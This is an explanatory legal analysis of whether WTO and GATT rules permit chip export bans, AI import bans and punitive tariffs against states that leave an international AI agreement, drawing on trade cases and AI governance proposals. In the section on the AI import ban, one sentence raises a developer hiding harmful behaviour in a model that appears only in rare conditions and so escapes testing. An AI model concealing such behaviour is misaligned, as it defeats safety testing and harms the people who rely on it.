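# WTO law limits on trade measures against states that leave an AI agreement

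## The proposed trade measures and the WTO rules they would break

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the body through which more than 160 members, accounting for nearly all world trade, agree on trade rules and settle disputes about them. It opened in 1995, when the Marrakesh Agreement created a permanent institution for the rules of an older treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947. GATT is still the WTO's main agreement on trade in goods, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists its basic rules as non-discrimination, reciprocity and tariff concessions. A member that believes another has broken those rules can bring a complaint before a panel, usually of three people. Until December 2019, either side could then appeal to a standing tribunal, the Appellate Body, which has lacked the judges to hear cases since.

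Several proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would enforce it through trade. Members would sell advanced chips only to one another, refuse products that contain an outsider's AI, or put tariffs on an outsider's goods. These measures face a legal difficulty because most outsiders would also be WTO members. A leaving state, meaning one that has quit the AI agreement but still belongs to the WTO, has the same rights under GATT after it withdraws as before. To lose them, it would also have to leave the WTO, by a separate notice that takes effect after six months. North Korea and Iran never joined the WTO, so a chip ban against either of them raises no GATT question.

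As of December 2026, no agreement in force both limits AI and cuts trade with outsiders. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) treats such an agreement as hypothetical and assumes that the NATO states and China would sign it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no trade penalties. The trade clauses exist only in researchers' drafts, which differ in what they would restrict.

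### Trade clauses in the AI proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains an early and detailed proposal for such measures. It proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states, rather than companies or individual models, for how well they regulate AI. Participating states would pass laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified states, and banning exports to those states of inputs such as specialised chips. GovAI's post about the report, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, includes a commitment to impose the import ban among the standards for certification, so a state that kept importing the banned goods would risk losing its own certificate.

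Requiring the bans for certification is meant to prevent free-riding. Punishing a rule-breaker also hurts the state that does it, so each state would rather leave the job to others. With this requirement, punishment happens by default and states would have to organise to stop it. Trager and colleagues warn, however, that if a large market left the agreement, the others might drop the requirement one after another, and the agreement might not survive.

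Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes restricting only exports. The proposed Secure Chips Agreement borrows from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that have not accepted international inspection. Members of the agreement would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that an International AI Agency had not found compliant with its safeguards. A state could regain access by complying. The measure would cover a narrow range of products, since Belfield puts these chips at less than 1% of all high-end chips. It would also need few participants, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

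All five of those exporters are WTO members (Taiwan as a separate customs territory), and a GATT complaint is brought against the government that applies a restriction, even if another treaty calls for it. These chip suppliers would therefore face almost all of the legal risk, even if dozens of other states signed. The Secure Chips Agreement would build on the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022, and China took the first step of a WTO complaint against those controls that December by requesting consultations.

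The most complete text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Article VI sets a presumption of approval for sales of AI chips between members. It sets a presumption of denial for sales of AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the treaty, so the licensing authority would refuse by default and the seller would have to give a reason for an exception. Members would also need authorisation to sell outsiders any other advanced chip, though these chips would move freely between members. The draft defines an advanced chip as one made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes the chips in many ordinary electronics.

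Article XI of the draft also allows the coalition's Executive Council to call for sanctions against a member that violates the agreement. Article XII allows members to sabotage or even bomb a project that is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they must first try milder measures, and the first ones listed are trade restrictions and economic sanctions. The draft does not specify which goods the restrictions would cover or how severe they would be.

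Articles VI and XII have different triggers, which will matter when a government has to justify its measures. Article VI's chip controls apply to a state because it is outside the treaty, while Article XII's sanctions require credible evidence that somebody is pursuing superintelligence or is about to. A state that used the draft's withdrawal clause and then did nothing suspicious would face the chip controls at once but might never face the sanctions.

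### Three example measures

Since the drafts leave so much open, it helps to fix three simplified measures and hold each against the same rules.

- The chip export ban: members stop selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the leaving state.
- The AI import ban: members refuse products that contain AI systems developed in the leaving state.
- The punitive tariff: members charge 25% on all goods from the leaving state, where the highest duty they have promised to charge is 3%.

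The chip export ban is a simple version of proposals by Belfield and by Scher and colleagues, and the AI import ban comes from Trager and colleagues. The punitive tariff comes from climate economics. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members would adopt a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into a product, because it is meant to make staying out expensive. In Nordhaus's model, voluntary climate agreements collapse because countries free-ride, while a modest tariff on non-members sustains a large and stable club. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) cites climate clubs as a possible way to overcome the obstacles to climate action, and its simulation lets each region set import tariffs against the others.

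Any agreement that suffers from free-riding could adopt this mechanism, not only one on carbon, and "economic sanctions" in an AI treaty could easily mean a tariff of this kind. Nordhaus did not assume that existing trade law would allow the uniform tariff, so his proposal included amendments that would expressly permit it and forbid the targeted countries to retaliate.

### The punitive tariff under Articles I and II

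Each WTO member has filed a schedule that lists products and the highest duty it may charge on each. Trade lawyers call this maximum the bound tariff, and Article II of GATT makes it enforceable. If the bound tariff on a $20,000 machine is 3%, the member may charge up to $600. The punitive tariff would be $5,000, which exceeds the limit by $4,400 and so breaches Article II, whatever the member's reasons for charging it.

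Real schedules set varying ceilings rather than a flat 3%. Members that joined the Information Technology Agreement of 1996 promised to charge no duty on semiconductors, computers and many related goods, so a 25% duty on those goods would exceed their ceiling by the full 25 percentage points. But many developing countries have ceilings far above the duties they charge. A member with a ceiling of 40% could raise its duty from 5% to 25% and stay within Article II.

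A higher tariff on the leaving state's goods would break Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule. Under this rule, a member that grants an advantage to any country's product must extend it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product of every WTO member. The *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT 1947)* (1947) applies the rule to customs duties and charges, the method of levying them, and all rules and formalities connected with importing and exporting. If a member charges 3% on steel from Brazil and 25% on the same steel from the leaving state, it has denied the leaving state the advantage of the lower rate.

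In 2020, the panel in *United States – Tariff Measures on Certain Goods from China* ruled on duties similar to the punitive tariff. The United States had imposed extra duties on Chinese goods from 2018 onwards, at 25% on the first list of products. The panel found that they breached Article I, because like goods from elsewhere were not subject to them, and Article II, because they exceeded the bound rates. The United States rested its defence on other grounds, including one of GATT's exceptions. A member imposing the punitive tariff would be in much the same position, since it would have little basis for disputing the breach and would need to justify it.

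### What "unconditionally" forbids

Members of an AI agreement could answer the charge of discrimination by arguing that they treat all countries alike, because any country can get the better treatment on the same terms, by joining the agreement or regulating AI to its standard. The leaving state had that treatment and gave it up. Whether this argument works depends on the meaning of "unconditionally".

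Until 1923 the United States generally read the most-favoured-nation clauses in its treaties as conditional. If it lowered a duty for France in return for a concession, Britain could claim the same duty only by offering a concession of equal worth. The word "unconditionally" ruled out that practice. On a narrow reading, it only prevents a member from demanding a concession in return for equal treatment, while on a broad reading it prevents the member from attaching any condition at all.

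*Belgian Family Allowances* (1952) was the first GATT case on the point and is also the closest to the AI proposals. Belgium charged a 7.5% levy on foreign goods bought by its public bodies, but exempted goods from countries whose family-allowance systems met the requirements of Belgian law. Norway and Denmark complained because Sweden had the exemption and they did not. The panel reasoned that an exemption granted to one country's goods had to go to all the others unconditionally, whether or not their family-allowance systems met the Belgian requirements. It did not rule definitively, because GATT applied only provisionally at the time and older national laws had some protection, but its reasoning is still widely cited.

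The scheme Trager and colleagues propose closely matches the family allowances case, with AI regulation in place of family allowances. It would admit goods only from certified states, so market access would depend on how the exporting country governs itself.

Later panels disagreed about how far the principle goes. In *Indonesia – Autos* (1998) the panel held that an advantage may not depend on any criterion unrelated to the imported product, which would rule out every test based on a country's laws. Two years later the panel in *Canada – Autos* found this too broad. It read Article I as allowing conditions that do not discriminate between products by origin, and it understood the condition in the Belgian case as one that did. *EC – Tariff Preferences* concerned extra tariff cuts that the European Union gave to twelve countries fighting the drug trade. In December 2003 the panel in that dispute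 relied on the dictionary meaning of "unconditionally" and read it as free of any condition.

In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body held that a member may attach conditions to an advantage, but not conditions that harm the competitive opportunities of like products from any other member. The European Union had banned seal products, with an exception for those from traditional Inuit hunts. The exception named no country, but in practice nearly all of Greenland's catch qualified for it and most of Canada's and Norway's did not, which was enough for a breach. A panel today would most likely start from this test.

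The disagreement over "unconditionally" makes no difference to the punitive tariff, because a rule that gives low duties to parties and a 25% duty to a non-party harms the leaving state's goods on any of these readings. It does matter for milder designs. Suppose that members admitted any product whose AI model had passed a safety test, and that any developer, including one in the leaving state, could submit a model for testing. This would still be illegal under the strictest reading, but the *Seal Products* test would allow it if the leaving state's developers could pass in practice. Trager and colleagues chose to certify jurisdictions rather than firms or projects, partly so that national regulators could keep control of sensitive information, but that choice is more open to challenge on this point of trade law.

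### The chip export ban under Articles XI and XIII

GATT restricts bans more tightly than tariffs. Article XI of *The Text of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, titled "General Elimination of Quantitative Restrictions", forbids members, with some exceptions, to maintain any prohibition or restriction on imports or exports other than duties, taxes and similar charges. This covers quotas and licences as well as outright bans. The rule applies as strictly to exports as to imports, so it also protects buyers' access to other members' goods.

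The chip export ban clearly falls under Article XI because it prohibits the sale of a product for export to another member. Replacing the ban with the licensing system of Scher and colleagues, under which an outsider might occasionally obtain a chip, would not help. Panels have treated licensing as a restriction where officials have discretion to refuse, since traders who cannot count on a licence cannot plan their trade. Under a presumption of denial, officials have that discretion and are expected to refuse. Article XI allows temporary export limits that relieve a critical shortage of essential products at home, but that exception would not cover a ban meant to keep chips out of one particular country for as long as it stays outside a treaty.

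Trager and colleagues are more optimistic. Their appendix on trade law calls import and export controls on AI products and their inputs compatible with trade law at first sight, but it goes straight to GATT's exceptions without testing the controls against Article XI. Skipping that step matters because the burden of proof shifts once the complaining state proves a breach. The government defending the controls must then show that they meet every condition of the exception it invokes. The relevant exceptions are the general exceptions in Article XX and the security exception in Article XXI. If the controls clearly breach Article XI, the government's defence depends entirely on one of these.

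Article XIII separately requires a member that restricts trade in a product to restrict it similarly for all countries, so even where GATT allows an export restriction, the member may not aim it at one destination. The chip export ban is aimed by design, so it breaks Article XIII as well as Article XI. It also breaks Article I, because the most-favoured-nation rule covers rules on exportation and protects products "destined for" other members as much as products coming from them. The ban would break these rules even if it covered only Belfield's narrow product range. Restricting one chip in 400,000 does less commercial damage than restricting all of them, and it would reduce what a winning state could claim in return, but Article XI has no threshold below which a ban is exempt.

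A government might hope to avoid these rules by putting nothing in writing. The chip industry is small enough that a minister could telephone three or four companies and ask them not to fill certain orders. A GATT case dealt with this kind of conduct in the same industry. In a 1986 arrangement with the United States on semiconductor trade, Japan undertook, among other things, to stop its firms from selling chips abroad at very low prices. Japan passed no law to do this. Its trade ministry asked producers and exporters not to sell below their own costs, collected data from each firm on costs and export prices, and published forecasts of supply and demand. The European Community, whose manufacturers had been buying cheap Japanese chips, complained.

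Japan replied that its requests were not binding. The panel in *Japan – Semi-Conductors* (1988) observed that Article XI covers "measures", a broader term than laws or regulations, so whether the requests had legal force did not settle the matter. It asked instead whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that firms had sufficient incentives to comply, or disincentives against refusing, and whether the scheme depended essentially on government action. It answered yes to both, and found that the requests and the accompanying monitoring and pressure formed a coherent system restricting exports, in breach of Article XI. It found that delays of up to three months in issuing export licences were a further breach.

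Under that test, a chipmaker's own decision to stop serving the leaving state raises no GATT issue, but there probably is one if the chipmaker stops because the ministry asked it to and keeps asking how much it sold there. The test would cover many of the dealings between governments and large technology companies. It is less clear how far it applies to newer techniques. Belfield describes chips that need a regularly renewed digital certificate and slow down or stop without it. If a government ordered the certificates withheld from chips that the leaving state bought years ago, the chips would already have been exported, and no panel has considered whether disabling a product after its sale restricts its exportation.

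### Taxing chips instead of banning them

Because Article XI leaves out "duties, taxes or other charges", a member may tax exports that it may not ban. The drafters of GATT generally preferred measures that work through price. A tax is visible, governments can bargain it down over time, and, unlike a ban, it lets trade continue for anyone willing to pay. Nearly every member has accepted ceilings on its import duties, but few have accepted any on export duties. A member could therefore put a 50% tax on all exports of AI chips without breaking Article XI or, in most cases, Article II.

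Article XI exempts export taxes from its ban on trade restrictions, but this exemption helps an AI agreement less than it appears to. Article I applies to charges on exports, so a tax only on chips bound for the leaving state would breach the most-favoured-nation rule. To be lawful, the tax would have to fall equally on chips bound for the agreement's own members, which defeats its purpose. The United States and China, the two leading powers in the draft by Scher and colleagues, face further obstacles. The US Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to give up export taxes on everything outside a short list of products, which does not include chips. If the tax were so high that nobody would pay it, the leaving state would call it a ban under another name. That argument has some force, though the wording of Article XI is against it.

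### The AI import ban

On its face, the AI import ban breaches Article XI as clearly as the chip export ban does, because members would turn goods away at the border. The details are more complicated, since the ban targets something inside the product.

The ban depends on the origin of the software rather than of the goods, so it would affect any country whose manufacturers buy software from the leaving state. For example, it would block a car assembled in South Korea with driver-assistance software from the leaving state. South Korea, which might itself be a loyal member of the AI agreement, would then have a GATT complaint, since Article XI protects the products of every WTO member. A fridge from the leaving state with no AI in it would still be allowed in. The number of potential complainants would grow as more ordinary products used AI.

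Under Articles I and XIII, the leaving state would have to show that its products are "like" those that members still admit. Panels look at physical properties, end uses, consumers' tastes and tariff classification. Two pairs of translating earphones that differ only in where their models were trained would be alike on most of these criteria. Members would reply that the models differ in safety, and could cite *EC – Asbestos* (2001), in which the Appellate Body accepted that a health risk can make one product unlike another. They would need evidence about the models to support this. A ban on everything developed in a given country, safe or unsafe, distinguishes products by origin, and panels have been willing to presume that products are alike when they differ only in origin.

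Members could also redraft the ban as a rule that no firm, domestic or foreign, may sell a product containing the leaving state's AI. Stopping such products at the border would then only enforce an internal rule. Under GATT's notes to Article III, that article covers such measures instead of Article XI, and it requires members to treat imports no less favourably than like domestic goods. In the early 1990s, two GATT panels ruled on American bans on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins. They limited this route to rules about products themselves, not how they are produced. But the member states never adopted those reports, and a built-in AI model is part of the product, while a fishing method is not part of a tin of tuna. The redrafted ban might well escape Article XI, and therefore Article XIII, but Article I would still apply because it expressly extends to the internal rules covered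 by Article III.

Trager and colleagues add that the bans could count as legitimate technical rules under another WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, particularly if an international organisation set the underlying standard. An international standard would help show that a rule is no stricter than necessary. But the agreement has its own most-favoured-nation rule for technical regulations, and a standard that admits one country's models but refuses the same models from another would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

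### Cloud and model access

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their Article VI would let non-members that cannot buy chips use those in member states through the cloud, under monitoring. They suggest that members could go further and cut off both cloud rental and remote access to AI models. These transactions involve no physical goods, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) governs them instead of GATT. Trager and colleagues note that some scholars doubt whether WTO law covers AI, since no WTO agreement mentions it, but Appellate Body decisions on other new technologies suggest that the existing rules apply.

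GATS requires a member to open its market, and to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones, only in the sectors where it has made a commitment and only to the extent of that commitment. Its most-favoured-nation rule applies more widely, but BNB Legal explains that members could list services to which they would not apply it. Two members of the same AI agreement could therefore take the same step against the leaving state and be in different legal positions because of what each wrote in its schedule in the 1990s.

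GATS protects foreign services and the firms that supply them, but it has no counterpart to GATT Article XI's ban on export restrictions. If the United States forbade its cloud companies to serve customers in the leaving state, those customers would lose a service, but the leaving state's own service firms would generally not be treated worse in the American market. A firm from the leaving state that sells software to Americans and runs it on American servers might have a claim, since losing the servers would damage its American business. Beyond such cases, GATS offers the leaving state little protection against a cut-off, so withholding remote access is legally safer than withholding the chips themselves.

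Blocking services from the leaving state would fall under GATS. A member that barred its residents from using the leaving state's AI models online would be treating that state's suppliers worse than like suppliers from elsewhere, which the most-favoured-nation rule forbids unless the member has listed an exemption. If the member had also committed to open its market in computer services, it would face a second claim. In *US – Gambling* (2005), the Appellate Body held that a complete ban on supplying a service over the internet amounts to a quota of zero, which a full commitment rules out. GATS has exceptions for public order, health and security that largely match those of GATT, so a member could try to justify a breach on similar grounds.

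For trade in goods, the table compares each measure with the four GATT articles before any exceptions apply. It includes the export tax as an alternative to the chip export ban.

| Measure | Article I: most-favoured-nation rule | Article II: bound tariffs | Article XI: bans and restrictions | Article XIII: equal restriction for all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export ban | Breach | Does not apply | Breach, even as a licensing system or an informal request backed by pressure | Breach |
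| AI import ban | Breach if the products are "like", which is probable | Does not apply | Breach, unless members redraft it as a rule on all sales, domestic ones included | Probable breach, with the same proviso |
| Punitive tariff | Breach | Breach wherever the bound tariff is below 25% | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Export tax on chips sold to the leaving state | Breach | No breach for most members; China's accession terms forbid the tax separately | Does not apply, though a prohibitive rate would invite argument | Does not apply |

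## Protected purposes and necessity under Article XX

A government that adopts any of the three example measures will need an exception to justify it. The general exceptions in Article XX of GATT list ten purposes for which a member may depart from GATT's other rules, including protecting human life, protecting public morals and enforcing domestic laws.

The WTO (2020) panel report in *United States – Tariff Measures* sets out the order in which panels test an Article XX defence. The panel first checks that the measure serves one of the listed purposes and has the link to that purpose that the relevant paragraph requires. A measure to protect life has to be "necessary", for example, while a conservation measure only has to be one "relating to" conservation. If the measure passes, the panel turns to the article's opening paragraph, the chapeau, which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination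 and disguised restrictions on trade. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, the order matters in practice because a government has to revise a measure that fails under the listed paragraphs, but if the measure fails only under the chapeau, the government can keep it and change how it applies it.

The government that invokes Article XX bears the burden of proof, so the complaining state mainly has to name less restrictive alternatives, and the defending government must then show why they are inadequate. Doyle (2014) observes that each element of the analysis gives that government another chance to lose. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group critical of WTO rules, puts the failure rate of general-exception defences at 96%. That figure probably overstates how strict the law is, because governments often invoke an exception for measures that were protectionist from the start, and the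 figure leaves out well-designed measures that were never challenged.

### The purposes that could fit

Paragraph (b) covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". It suits an agreement whose members fear that an uncontrolled AI system could kill people on a large scale. Governments seldom lose because they chose the wrong purpose. According to Public Citizen, paragraphs (b) and (g) account for more than 40% of the exceptions that panels have analysed, and only one case failed because the measure did not match the purpose. If the agreement also dealt with privacy or biased algorithms, those parts would need a different paragraph of Article XX.

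Paragraph (a) covers public morals, which panels define as a community's or nation's "standards of right and wrong conduct". They have accepted limiting gambling, protecting animal welfare, combating money laundering and bridging the digital divide as public morals aims. A government must show that the moral concern exists in its own society. For AI, it could point to opinion polls or parliamentary debates, and its case would be stronger if it had already banned its own companies from building the systems it objects to.

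Paragraph (a), on public morals, has an advantage for a government whose fears are scientifically contested, because the Appellate Body has rejected the argument that a member must identify a risk to its public morals. A society that thinks it wrong to risk everyone's lives could therefore rely on (a) without first proving how likely the harm is. It would still have to show that its trade measure was necessary to protect that moral standard.

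Two other paragraphs fit poorly, though they look relevant. Paragraph (g) concerns exhaustible natural resources. Panels have read the term broadly enough to include clean air, but AI chips are manufactured goods, and the agreement's members would not be trying to conserve them. Paragraph (j) concerns products in short supply, which AI chips sometimes are. In *India – Solar Cells* (2016), the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government relying on (j) must consider supply from all domestic and foreign sources and how supply and demand change over time. Even in a real shortage, (j) entitles every WTO member to an equitable share of the international supply, and the chip export ban would deny the leaving state any share.

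### Enforcing a treaty under paragraph (d)

Paragraph (d) excuses measures necessary "to secure compliance with laws or regulations" that are themselves consistent with GATT. Members of an AI agreement could try to use it to defend measures that enforce the agreement, but relying on it is risky. Public Citizen found that (d) made up 35% of the exceptions it analysed but 67% of those that failed on subject matter.

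*Mexico – Soft Drinks* (2006) is the main obstacle. Mexico taxed soft drinks sweetened with anything other than cane sugar, which hurt American producers of corn syrup. Mexico argued that the United States was breaking its promises on sugar under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and that the tax was necessary to make the United States comply. The WTO's Appellate Body held that "laws or regulations" are rules within the legal system of the member invoking the exception, and that they do not include another member's treaty obligations.

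The Appellate Body relied partly on the text of (d), whose examples, such as customs enforcement and patents, are matters that states normally regulate at home. It also noted that other GATT provisions mention international agreements expressly when they cover them. It was concerned that Mexico's reading would let a member use (d) to punish breaches of WTO law without following the WTO's rules on retaliation. Panels would also have to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA. In a dispute over an AI treaty, they might have to decide whether a government had secretly trained a model above the permitted size.

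A state that has lawfully withdrawn from an AI agreement would have an even stronger argument than the United States did. NAFTA still bound the United States, but the withdrawn state would have no remaining obligation for the others to enforce.

Members could instead write the treaty's rules into their own law. In *India – Solar Cells*, India required some solar power developers to use Indian-made cells and modules. It defended this as a way to comply with climate and sustainable development commitments, citing four international and four domestic instruments. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that treaty rules can qualify if a member has incorporated them into domestic law or if they have direct effect there. But there must be an actual rule, set out with enough precision and authority to guide conduct. India's policies and plans mostly stated aspirations. The section of its Electricity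 Act that did impose a duty only required the authorities to prepare and publish an electricity policy and plan.

An AI agreement could avoid India's mistake if each member enacted a precise domestic rule, such as a law forbidding everyone within its jurisdiction to exceed Scher and colleagues' cap on computing power. The chip export ban might then help to enforce that rule, because a company that could not train a large model at home might otherwise ship its chips to the leaving state and train it there. But this argument covers only evasion by people subject to the member's law, and the leaving state's own laboratories would not break that law by exceeding the cap.

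The AI import ban could enforce a national safety standard, provided the standard applied equally to domestic products. The ban could not rely on a law that only barred the leaving state's AI, because Article XX(d) covers only measures that enforce GATT-consistent laws. The punitive tariff, a 25% duty on shoes, does not enforce any rule about training AI.

### How panels decide what is necessary

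Most of the difficulty comes from the word "necessary", which appears in paragraphs (a), (b) and (d). The Appellate Body set out the modern test in *Korea – Beef* (2000). Korea had made small shops choose between selling imported and domestic beef, to stop butchers from passing off cheaper imports as Korean. The Appellate Body described necessity as a range, from merely "making a contribution to" an aim up to being "indispensable" to it. A necessary measure has to fall much closer to the indispensable end.

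To decide whether a measure is necessary, a panel first weighs the importance of its aim, its contribution to that aim and the amount of trade it restricts. If the measure seems necessary, the panel then compares it with alternatives that the complaining state proposes. An alternative must restrict trade less, provide the level of protection that the government has chosen, and be reasonably available, which rules out options with prohibitive costs or serious technical difficulties.

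Korea lost because it already dealt with similar fraud in other trades through inspections, record-keeping and fines, and could have done the same for beef. The Appellate Body also inferred how much protection Korea wanted from the measure it chose. Eliminating the fraud would probably have required a total import ban, so Korea presumably aimed only to reduce it. This reasoning could be used against an AI agreement that banned chip sales to outsiders but let them rent the same chips through the cloud. A state that had left would argue that the members evidently tolerated some risk, and that monitored sales would protect them equally well.

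In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), the Appellate Body upheld France's ban on asbestos because of the high level of protection France had chosen. Canada, a major exporter, had argued that rules for handling asbestos safely ("controlled use") would be enough. The Appellate Body called the protection of human life and health "vital and important in the highest degree" and found that France was entitled to try to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease. France did not have to accept controlled use as an alternative because it would leave part of the risk in place.

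The WTO's Appellate Body took the same approach to an import ban in *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007). Discarded tyres collect water where mosquitoes that spread dengue and malaria can breed, and they give off toxic smoke if they burn. Retreaded tyres become waste sooner than new ones, and Brazil wanted to reduce these risks as far as possible. The European Communities proposed landfill, stockpiling, incineration and recycling instead of the ban. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that the first three carried health risks of their own and that recycling cost too much to deal with enough tyres.

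The European Communities also suggested that Brazil enforce its existing collection and disposal schemes better. The Appellate Body rejected this alternative because the schemes and the ban were parts of one comprehensive policy, and replacing one part with another would weaken the whole. It upheld the finding that the ban was necessary, although the ban later failed under the chapeau. The reasoning about comprehensive policies would help defend export controls under an AI agreement that also included inspections and limits on training. A complaining state could not defeat the controls merely by pointing to those other measures as alternatives.

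### A disputed risk of catastrophe

When WTO panels considered asbestos and waste tyres, both had already made people ill, and the scientific dispute was mostly about how to manage the danger. No panel has considered a danger like losing control of an AI system, where no catastrophe has occurred and experts disagree about whether one is likely.

The case law is fairly favourable to such a claim. In *EC – Asbestos*, the Appellate Body held that a government may assess a risk without quantifying it, and may depart from majority scientific opinion if it relies in good faith on a qualified and respected source. In *EC – Hormones* (1998), a case under the WTO's separate agreement on food safety, the Appellate Body observed that responsible governments commonly act with caution where damage to health may be irreversible. But in the same report it refused to treat the theoretical uncertainty that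 always remains in science as a risk that could support a ban. A government relying on Article XX(b) should therefore bring studies and expert witnesses to explain how a catastrophe could happen, because its case would be weak if it argued only that nobody can prove AI is safe.

A low probability of catastrophe does not make preventing it a less important aim. If a member believed that unrestricted AI development had a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 80 million lives. A panel could not verify the 1%, and would not need to, because each member chooses its own level of protection. The member's harder task would be to show how much its trade measure reduced the danger.

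In *Brazil – Retreaded Tyres*, the Appellate Body did not require Brazil to quantify its ban's contribution to its objective. It allowed governments to rely on projections, or on reasoning from tested hypotheses supported by evidence, and mentioned measures against global warming as an example of action whose results take time to appear. For the chip export ban, the hypotheses might be that dangerous systems need very large numbers of advanced chips, that the leaving state cannot get enough of them elsewhere, and that someone there would use them to build such a system. A government can test the first two with data on past training runs and the chip market. The third depends much more on judgement, and a panel would probably spend most of its time on it.

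### Dangers that arise abroad

The leaving state might argue that Article XX does not cover measures aimed at what happens in its own data centres. Paragraph (b) does not specify whose life a measure must protect or where the danger must come from. In 1991, the first GATT tuna panel limited (b) to life within the regulating state's jurisdiction, but the second panel rejected that limit in 1994. The Appellate Body left the question open in *US – Shrimp* (1998), since the endangered turtles also swam in American waters.

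An AI agreement may not need to settle whether Article XX lets a member protect the lives of people outside its territory. If a system built in the leaving state could kill people everywhere, a member that tries to prevent this is protecting its own population. The objection that the people at risk are abroad has more force if the AI threatens mainly the leaving state's own citizens, for instance through unsafe medical software that nobody exports. A member that cut off trade to protect those citizens might have to rely on the public morals exception instead, as the European Union did in *EC – Seal Products* to defend its ban on goods from seals killed largely outside its territory.

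### Why the public morals defence of the China tariffs failed

*United States – Tariff Measures* is the best guide to the punitive tariff, because the United States also used broad duties to make another government change its policies. The United States accused China of stealing American technology and forcing companies to hand it over, and said that this offended American standards of right and wrong. It argued that the tariffs were necessary to protect public morals because they raised the cost of the practices and gave China a reason to stop.

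Over China's objections, the WTO panel agreed that norms against theft and unfair competition could count as public morals, even though they had an economic side and the tariff notices did not mention morals. It also accepted that protecting these norms was highly important to the United States. It noted that a tariff restricts trade less than an import ban, but found that duties on such a wide range of products had significant effects on trade.

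The defence failed because the United States did not show how the duties contributed to its moral aim. The panel looked for a "genuine relationship of ends and means" between the two, and examined how the United States had chosen the products. The first list covered about $34 billion of imports a year. American officials said these products benefited from the Chinese policies in question but gave little evidence, and the list included fish, textiles and wood products with no obvious connection to those policies. The officials had ranked products by the likely effect on American consumers and selected those with the lowest impact. Importers could also obtain an exemption if, for example, a product was available only from China or the duty would cause severe economic harm. Two products that benefited from the same policies could therefore be treated differently, and the United States did not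 explain how this served its moral aim.

The second list covered about $200 billion of imports, and the United States did not claim that all of them benefited from the practices. The United States had added these imports after China retaliated against the first list, and it called the new duties "derivative" of the original ones. The panel replied that one measure's contribution cannot be used to establish another's. Since the United States had not shown any contribution, the panel did not consider alternatives, and China had not proposed any.

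China and the European Union argued that a government may tax products to put pressure on the state that makes them only if the products themselves have some connection with the moral wrong. The United States argued that nothing in Article XX requires this. The panel did not settle the question in the abstract, and found that the United States had not adequately explained its measures on either view. The United States then appealed, so WTO members have not adopted the report. It is still the fullest treatment of broad tariffs under Article XX, and a later panel would probably start from it.

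### The chip export ban and the AI import ban

The chip export ban has the strongest claim to necessity, because it can reduce the danger even if the leaving state never changes its mind. A laboratory cannot carry out a very large training run without enough chips. The ban's contribution depends on the leaving state having no other supplier. It would be large if all five exporters that Belfield identifies enforced the ban, and much smaller if one of them stayed out or was itself the leaving state. Chips that the leaving state already owned would also reduce it.

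Belfield's narrow version of the ban keeps the trade restriction small relative to the aim. If a ban covered everything Scher and colleagues define as an advanced chip, its defenders would have to explain how a chip in a household appliance adds to the risk.

The leaving state would then propose alternatives. It might offer to buy only chips with the renewable certificates that Belfield describes, or to place them in data centres open to inspectors. Members could reply, as Brazil did about landfill, that these options carry their own risks, since someone might disable the controls or expel the inspectors. The strength of that reply would depend on the technology and on the leaving state's behaviour. The alternative would hardly be available if the state had refused all inspection, but a total ban would be much harder to defend if it had left the agreement over some other issue and still welcomed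 inspectors.

Whether Article XX could justify the AI import ban depends on the danger members cite. If they fear that AI from the leaving state will make cars crash or medical devices fail, keeping those products out directly protects their own consumers. Members would need evidence that the products are unsafe. The obvious alternative is to test each model and admit those that pass, so the ban would count as necessary only if testing could not detect the relevant faults, for example because a developer might have hidden a harmful behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. This is a real technical concern, but members would have to explain why they trust the same tests for their own models.

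If members instead fear superintelligence, refusing fridges that run the leaving state's software does little by itself to reduce that risk. They could argue that the ban slows AI research there by cutting developers' revenue. *EC – Seal Products* gives this argument some support, because the Appellate Body accepted that the seal ban could contribute to its aim by reducing demand for products of inhumane hunts. The link is weaker for AI, because income from a fridge's voice assistant may never reach a frontier laboratory, and a laboratory with state funding may not need it. The argument would be stronger for a ban limited to products from the companies that run the largest training projects.

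### The punitive tariff and the argument for pressure

The punitive tariff reduces the danger only if it persuades the leaving state to return or deters other states from leaving, because it does not itself remove any dangerous product from the market or any chip from a laboratory. The 1994 tuna panel held that a measure which works only by forcing other countries to change their policies cannot be "necessary" under Article XX(b), which would defeat the tariff, but the members never adopted the report. The Appellate Body later said in *US – Shrimp* that conditioning imports on an exporter's policies does not by itself rule out a defence.

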